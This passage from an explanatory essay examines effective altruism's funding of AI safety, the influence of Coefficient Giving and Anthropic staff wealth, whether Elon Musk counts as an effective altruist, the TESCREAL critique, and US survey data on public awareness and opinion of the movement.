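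The 20% is the weakest assumption, because the employees have not announced a common plan. Pollard found that groups working on global health and animal welfare were hoping for the same money, and Peter Singer called it a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. It is hard to predict the employees' giving from Anthropic's own gifts so far. The company has promised $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs. It has also given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which counts as political spending rather than charity.

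This money would make AI safety less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna but more dependent on Anthropic. A researcher who hopes for a grant from the company's staff has a reason not to criticise Anthropic. There will be many separate donors, and some may welcome criticism of their employer, but most of their wealth will depend on its share price. Torres, who regards Anthropic as "basically an EA organization", expects the sale to bring billions of dollars into the movement and thinks people should worry about this.

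### Who chooses, and who receives

Critics of the movement's funding often complain both that a few rich people decide which questions the field studies and that the money circulates among insiders. *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism* introduces a critique of the first kind, which objects to the disproportionate influence of a few wealthy people and to the movement's lack of global representation.

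Good evidence supports the first complaint. FAR AI has several funders, including Tallinn's fund and Schmidt Sciences, and announced its 2025 funding in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists a single grant of $28.7 million from Open Philanthropy in September 2025, payable over three years. If the announcement includes that grant, as seems likely from the dates, Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money. A researcher whose approach does not interest Open Philanthropy would struggle to build an organisation of the same size.

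Coefficient has also influenced who works in the field. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by people connected with Stanford, which grew into ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme. MATS started with five fellows and now trains around 100 people at a time. It accepts 4% to 7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its former scholars work full time on AI safety or security. Some work at the largest AI companies and in government institutes. Berger presents this as a success, with some justification. But one funder and one admissions team also influenced many of the people who now decide what safety research should be.

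The same letter gives an example of the second complaint. Berger discloses in a footnote that his wife joined MATS in December 2025 as a research manager, after ten years as a data scientist at Uber. Nothing suggests that she got the job improperly, and Coefficient had already been funding MATS for years. But a funder and a grantee with family ties need firm rules about who approves future grants.

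Davis makes a much broader version of the complaint in the Jacobin article, published on November 23. He argues that the movement's principles now matter less than building "a playground and safety net" for a small, privileged group. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* quotes a writer who says that effective altruists once went without restaurant meals to give more to malaria charities, but that the movement now treats such comforts as necessary for people protecting humanity's future.

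This is a fair description of some spending, such as conferences and fellowships whose main product is more effective altruists, but it goes too far as a description of AI safety as a whole. Someone has to do the research, and paying a researcher who believes in the cause is no more circular than paying a doctor who believes in medicine. A better test is whether people outside the movement can use or check the results. Grants to universities for published research often pass this test, while retreats for existing members usually don't. Davis's strongest evidence is the comparison with global health, which is for 2025. In 2026 Coefficient promised GiveWell's programmes more than twice what Davis counts for all long-term risks in 2025.

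Money for the movement can also reach people outside it. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) describes a programme that has made over 60 grants, worth more than $30 million, since 2022. Some of the grants pay organisations to persuade other donors to support global health charities.

In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, the development economist Scharpf (2026) objects to the credit the movement takes as well as to its money. Scharpf points out that Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee were testing anti-poverty programmes with controlled trials years before the movement existed. They won the 2019 Nobel Prize in economics for this work. Scharpf also argues that promising to give billions away does not excuse Anthropic for building a technology that it warns could be catastrophic. The founders would presumably reply that they build it to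 make it safer, but their donations do not strengthen that defence.

Coefficient's main reply to concerns about concentrated funding is that it wants more donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) said that dropping the name Open Philanthropy reflected its work for several major philanthropists. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before. Moskovitz and Tuna still provided about four fifths of the total. New donors who follow Coefficient's recommendations also bring money but few new opinions, because the same staff choose the grants.

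In a second reply, about how those staff choose, Berger warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. Coefficient says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its money across several approaches. It also admits that it is probably mildly biased towards its own work over GiveWell's, and gives GiveWell slightly more to correct for this.

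The funders' best defence is that when Open Philanthropy began paying for AI safety in 2015, hardly any other foundation was interested, so the choice was often between a few donors and none. That explains how the field came to depend on one couple, but it is a weaker reason for the dependence to continue now that a single company's staff have pledged more than $20 billion.

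## Whether Musk is an effective altruist, and what the public thinks

Effective altruism has no membership list, so nobody can look up whether Elon Musk belongs to it. People who say he does may mean that he calls himself an effective altruist, shares the movement's beliefs, gives the way its members give, or has worked in its institutions, or that its members consider him one of them. Someone can easily meet only one of these criteria. For example, a doctor who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities gives like an effective altruist, even if she has never heard of the movement.

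Musk fails the first test because he does not explicitly identify with any movement defined by someone else, with the possible exception of Trump's, according to a profile that the Deccan Herald ran as he left the Trump administration in 2025. Bostrom wrote in an email for the profile that Musk seemed "inclined to do his own thinking". Musk came closest to adopting a label in his 2022 post about MacAskill's book, but that label was longtermism, which a person can accept without giving anything to charity.

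### Musk's views beside MacAskill's book

Musk's beliefs are the best reason to consider him an effective altruist. In 2022 he shared Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and called it "Likely the most important paper ever written". MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* is a better test of whether he shares the movement's beliefs, because it covers most of the subjects he talks about and he said it matched his philosophy.

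The book starts from the claims that future people matter, that there may be enormous numbers of them, and that people today can affect how their lives go. Musk agrees. In 2023 he said that AI far smarter than any human was potentially the most pressing existential risk, and in 2025 he told Senator Ted Cruz there was a 20% chance that killer robots would annihilate humanity. MacAskill also ranks AI among the gravest dangers, along with engineered pandemics.

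But Musk sees threats to humanity's future in many more places. He has said the biggest existential danger is that programmers might put "the woke mind virus", his name for progressive ideas about identity, into AI. He imagined a machine that had learned to treat misgendering someone as worse than nuclear war and killed everyone to make sure it never happened, which is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser with a different goal. His claim that a 2025 court election in Wisconsin would affect "the entire destiny of humanity" is harder to defend. He has also cited the expanding sun as a reason to settle other planets, while admitting that people have several hundred million years to do it. Cause prioritisation would rank such a remote danger near the bottom.

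Musk and MacAskill's biggest practical disagreement is over Mars. Musk calls a settlement there "life insurance of life collectively" and says people must make it self-sufficient before a nuclear war or a meteor ends the chance. MacAskill is wary of haste. His book treats the first serious efforts to settle space as one of the events that might lock in one group's values for a very long time, which is a reason to delay them. The Conversation cites political scientist Daniel Deudney's related argument that a rush into space could end in a form of interplanetary totalitarianism. Mars is also poor insurance against AI, the danger Musk rates highest. A colony might survive an asteroid strike on Earth, but an AI able to kill everyone here could probably reach Mars too.

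MacAskill and Musk are closest on birth rates. MacAskill mostly worries that a shrinking population will have fewer researchers, so that progress could stall while humanity is still able to destroy itself, and he counts having children as one way to do good. Musk, who had 13 children by the time of the profile, fears that people will disappear: "If you don't make new humans, there's no humanity." He also wrote in 2022 that population collapse was a much bigger risk than global warming. MacAskill doesn't set the two against each other, and holds up the spread of clean energy, to which Tesla has contributed a good deal, as a model of what longtermists should support.

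In February 2025, while his staff were dismantling USAID, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy". He added that empathy was good but that people needed to think it through. An effective altruist could have made that second point, since the movement has always argued that feelings draw people to the child in front of them and that they should calculate as well. But effective altruists' calculations lead them to send more money to distant strangers. MacAskill's book treats the abolition of slavery, which depended on people caring about strangers, as one of history's great moral changes.

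MacAskill rejected the match in 2025, writing that longtermism "isn't about ignoring present-day suffering in favor of speculative futures" and that the way to protect the future was to maintain international cooperation, not to dismantle the institutions that make it possible. So Musk accepts the book's premise and some of its worries, but not much of its advice.

### Giving, institutions and members

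Musk's foundation gives most of its money to a nonprofit that his own family office runs, which is not how effective altruists give. A 2021 exchange also shows the difference in method. The head of the UN World Food Programme asked Musk and Jeff Bezos for $6 billion, and Musk offered to pay if the UN could prove that the money would end world hunger. The programme's head said it would not, but would save 42 million people from starvation, and produced a plan. Musk does not appear to have donated.

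Musk set a condition that no charity could meet, since hardly any gift ends a problem. An effective altruist would have asked how much good the money would do. The programme's figures come to $143 for each of the 42 million people, about a twenty-fifth of what GiveWell's cheapest recommended charity needs to save a life. That is suspiciously cheap, and GiveWell's staff would have examined the estimate. Many of those people would probably have survived without the food.

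His defenders reply that his companies are his philanthropy. In 2017 he wrote to a Tesla lawyer that he wanted a larger pay package, potentially worth $55.8 billion, to reduce existential risk by spending as much as possible on Mars. This looks a lot like earning to give. Max Tegmark says that Musk makes money now and spends it on the long-term future. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, predicts that Musk will be history's greatest philanthropist because he will direct a trillion-dollar fortune towards what he sees as a better world.

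Musk may well be sincere about Mars. He gave $5,000 to the Mars Society in 2001, long before anyone could suspect him of using Mars to justify a pay package. But nothing suggests that he compared Mars with other ways of reducing existential risk and found it the best. Even Robert Zubrin, who started the Mars Society and wants people to go to Mars for the science, thinks Musk's plan for a colony is "nuts".

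Musk has played a small part in effective altruism's institutions. He advised two organisations that study existential risk, funded grants that went partly to a third, and spoke at one EA Global conference. He has held no known post at the Centre for Effective Altruism, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours or GiveWell.

Effective altruists used to be keener to claim Musk. In 2015 they filled two rooms to hear him, and in 2022 MacAskill tried to bring him together with Bankman-Fried. Torres complains that MacAskill has never said he regrets fostering that friendship. But after the aid cuts, Peter Singer said of Musk, "If you were altruistic at all, you would have paid more attention" to the effect on hundreds of millions of people. Musk's politics also make him less appealing to a movement whose members mostly lean left. He has donated to AI safety in the past and shares some longtermist beliefs,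 but "effective altruist" is the wrong term for him.

### TESCREAL

Some critics think these distinctions miss what Musk and the movement have in common. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym TESCREAL for what they call a bundle of overlapping ideologies:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds
- **Extropianism:** an especially optimistic form of transhumanism from the late 1980s
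- **Singularitarianism:** machines will soon surpass human intelligence, and people should help to bring this about
- **Cosmism:** humanity should spread through space and merge with its technology
- **Rationalism:** the outlook of the community around LessWrong
- **Effective altruism**
- **Longtermism**

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces the paper in which Gebru and Torres set out their case. They ask how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI. They argue that the values behind it come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition, whose followers wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children.

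Part of their argument is about shared origins. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. In the 1990s transhumanists met on the extropians' mailing list, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part before they became the best-known writers on AI risk. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses embryo selection as one way to produce more intelligent people. The funders also overlap, since Thiel and Tallinn both funded Yudkowsky's institute, and Tallinn and Musk both gave to Bostrom's.

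Gebru and Torres conclude that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders escape responsibility. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) presents this criticism alongside other critics' charge of elitism, which is that rich people worry about extinction because it is the one harm from AI that would reach them as soon as everyone else.

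The paper also makes an argument about engineering, which opens a summary in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but nobody can properly test an AGI because nobody can list everything it will be used for. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. This is a good argument, and it does not depend on any link to Julian Huxley. Holden Karnofsky, whom the TESCREAL label would cover, made a related case in 2012 for building tools rather than agents.

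Musk seems to fit the TESCREAL bundle better than he fits effective altruism. He wants to settle Mars and raise birth rates, and his company Neuralink aims to connect brains to AI. Gebru and Torres have said that Trump's 2024 campaign and second presidency serve TESCREAL ideals, partly because of Trump's closeness to Musk.

Members of the groups reply that people who use the label infer what others believe from whom they associate with. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative at all, and objects that Torres treats separate philosophies as one movement and takes thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, although the label implies he is great friends with them. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who write from the left and are sympathetic to transhumanism, call TESCREAL a conspiracy theory because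 some of the philosophies in it contradict one another.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the critics' method to the critics themselves, tracing their talk of apocalypse and utopia to Christian arguments of the early and mid twentieth century about whether people can build heaven on earth. If an idea's ancestry could refute it, this would count against Gebru and Torres too.

They have answers to some of this. Their claim is about the ideas behind the race to build AGI, so it does not require every member to hold all seven. Globaia, which publishes a guide to the paper, adds that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. Torres also denies that quarrels within the bundle disprove it, arguing in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that people who want to speed AI up and people who fear it share an origin, and that their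 quarrel makes sense only against that background. When the philosopher Seth Lazar called the concept "highly polemical" and said it ignored other strands in the history of AI, Torres answered that being polemical was in the eye of the beholder.

Lazar has a point about the other strands. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned, decades before the extropians started their mailing list, that increasingly efficient machines might come to dominate people.

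The personal and financial ties are real, and the early history of AI safety is hard to tell without them. The label is much less useful for predicting what anyone will do. It covers Marc Andreessen, who wants AI developed as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky, who wants to stop its development. In 2025 it covered both Musk, who boasted of shredding USAID, and the donors who paid for emergency malaria medicine after the cuts. The charge of continuing racism needs evidence about people working today, which a shared mailing list in the 1990s does not provide.

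### AI safety as a community

Sociologists have studied how these ties work without relying on anyone's ancestry. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, asked how people who worry about AI keep their community going. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They studied its career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

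They found that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers on the same forums. At each step the student learns about AI from the same people who give career advice. Members then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations and carry the community's ideas into public debate.

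*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research (2026)*, which proposes a code of conduct for the field, uses the study to warn that members of the community may all come to think alike, because the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and a small group has a large influence on policy. It recommends requiring researchers to publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can check their claims.

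Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, so their work cannot show that AI safety is unusually closed. Most academic fields have their own jargon, prizes and career ladders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the field built its own intellectual community outside universities, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths as well as its problems.

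Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured who writes papers with whom in AI safety and in AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the 6,442 by the share of safety and ethics keywords in each, then mapped the links among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of them.

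Overall, 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. Safety researchers worked with other safety researchers 73.5% of the time, and ethics researchers worked with other ethics researchers 68.2% of the time. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one camp rose to 90.7%.

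So AI safety is inward-looking, but only slightly more so than the field its critics come from. The two fields are also less separate than the headline figure suggests, since about half of the 4,564 authors had used both kinds of keyword. The study may understate how closed the effective altruist part of AI safety is, because it leaves out web forums and non-conference papers, where much of the work Ahmed's team describes appears.

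### What the public has heard

*How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports a survey of 6,130 American adults that Rethink Priorities ran in April 2022, before Musk's post and the fall of FTX. Rethink Priorities has close ties to the movement and had run an earlier survey with the Centre for Effective Altruism. About 19% of respondents said they had heard of effective altruism. After checking whether they could say anything accurate about it, the researchers estimated that 2.6% really had.

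Such checks matter because people recognise the words "effective" and "altruism" and assume they know the phrase. In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they were familiar with effective altruism and, without checking the answers, reported that 22% were. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, by researchers from Rethink Priorities, called this result "exceptionally unlikely to be true".

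| Survey of US adults | Sample | Claim to have heard of it | Show some knowledge | Show clear knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| YouGov, 2023 | 1,000 | 22% | not checked | not checked |
| Rethink Priorities, October 2023 | – | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| Rethink Priorities, February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |

In the 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities showed people a list of terms and asked which they had heard of. The list included an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which 8% said they had heard of, while only 5% said the same of longtermism. Rethink Priorities then asked anyone who ticked effective altruism and said they had a basic understanding of it to explain it. It counted an answer as showing clear knowledge if it mentioned a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity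 or careers, or a person or scandal connected with the movement.

The movement's critics and defenders are therefore arguing about something that perhaps one American in a hundred can describe. Some names connected with it are far better known. In the same survey, 62% had heard of OpenAI, 20% of Sam Bankman-Fried, 16% of FTX and 6% of GiveWell. Between 1% and 2% said they had heard of MacAskill and Bostrom, about the same share as for a fictitious person.

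### What people think of it

Most people who know about effective altruism like it. In 2025, 65% to 70% of them viewed it positively and 20% to 28% negatively, depending on how strictly the researchers defined knowledge. *Pulse 2024*, the previous round of the same survey, polled 4,890 people between July and September and found that 51% of those with clear knowledge had a positive view and 38% a negative one. The difference between the two years probably doesn't reflect a large improvement, because the 2025 sample of knowledgeable people was small. If under 1% of about 5,600 respondents had clear knowledge, the 2025 figure rests on about 50 answers, and a dozen people could have moved it.

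The FTX scandal made effective altruism notorious among people who follow the news, but public awareness of the movement did not rise dramatically between May 2022 and October 2023. The scandal may have damaged the movement's reputation among those who knew of it. In 2025, people with clear knowledge of effective altruism gave it an average rating of 4.4 if they had also heard of FTX and 5.6 if they had not. The scandal is an obvious explanation for the gap, though people who have heard of FTX may also be more sceptical of ambitious charities in general. Awareness of FTX has since fallen by three percentage points in less than a year.

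Rethink Priorities also described the movement to people who had not heard of it, saying that effective altruists use evidence to work out how to do the most good and mostly support work on global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. Of these people, 57% were positive, 36% neutral and 7% negative. The positive share had been 64% in the 2024 round, and it fell most among Republicans, older people and those with less education. By 2025, 67% of Democrats were positive, compared with 50% of Republicans.

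This description is friendly. It does not mention Bankman-Fried, Anthropic or how much of the money goes to AI, and few people will say they oppose using evidence to do good. The answers show that few people object to the idea, but not how they would react to the movement as its opponents describe it. All of these surveys also came before the Trump administration's campaign of September 2026, which introduced many Americans to effective altruism with a hostile description.

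### How members rank AI

Effective altruists have never agreed that AI comes first. In surveys of the movement up to 2020, they rated global poverty higher than any other single cause, although AI was gaining on it and the most involved members tended to favour long-term risks. Coefficient Giving's grants for 2025 show that funding has since shifted further towards AI than members' opinions had by 2020.

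Members' ranking of causes can easily differ from the movement's spending, because so few people supply most of the money. A member who thinks malaria matters most counts as much as any other in a survey, but has perhaps $5,000 a year to give. The description of effective altruism as an AI movement fits its largest funder better than its members.

### Measuring Musk's effect

None of these surveys isolates Musk's effect on the movement's image. Comparing results from before and after his 2022 post would not isolate it either, because FTX collapsed three months later and would obscure any change he caused. The decline among people who had not heard of effective altruism is unlikely to reflect his influence, since they did not know about his connection with it.

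A survey would first have to ask people who know the movement which names and events come to mind, without suggesting any. If hardly anyone mentions Musk, his effect is probably small. Finding enough of these people would be difficult. If one person in a hundred knows the movement, interviewing 500 who do would mean screening about 50,000.

An experiment would be easier. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups and give them all the same neutral description of effective altruism. The first group would read nothing else, the second would also read that Musk had called a leading effective altruist's book a close match for his philosophy, and the third would also read about Bankman-Fried. Researchers would need about 1,550 people per group for a good chance of detecting a fall from 57% positive to 52%. The total of 4,650 is fewer than Rethink Priorities interviewed in 2025.

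The researchers would also have to ask what people already thought of Musk and report results for Republicans and Democrats separately. His praise might attract one party and repel the other, and the average could then show no effect.
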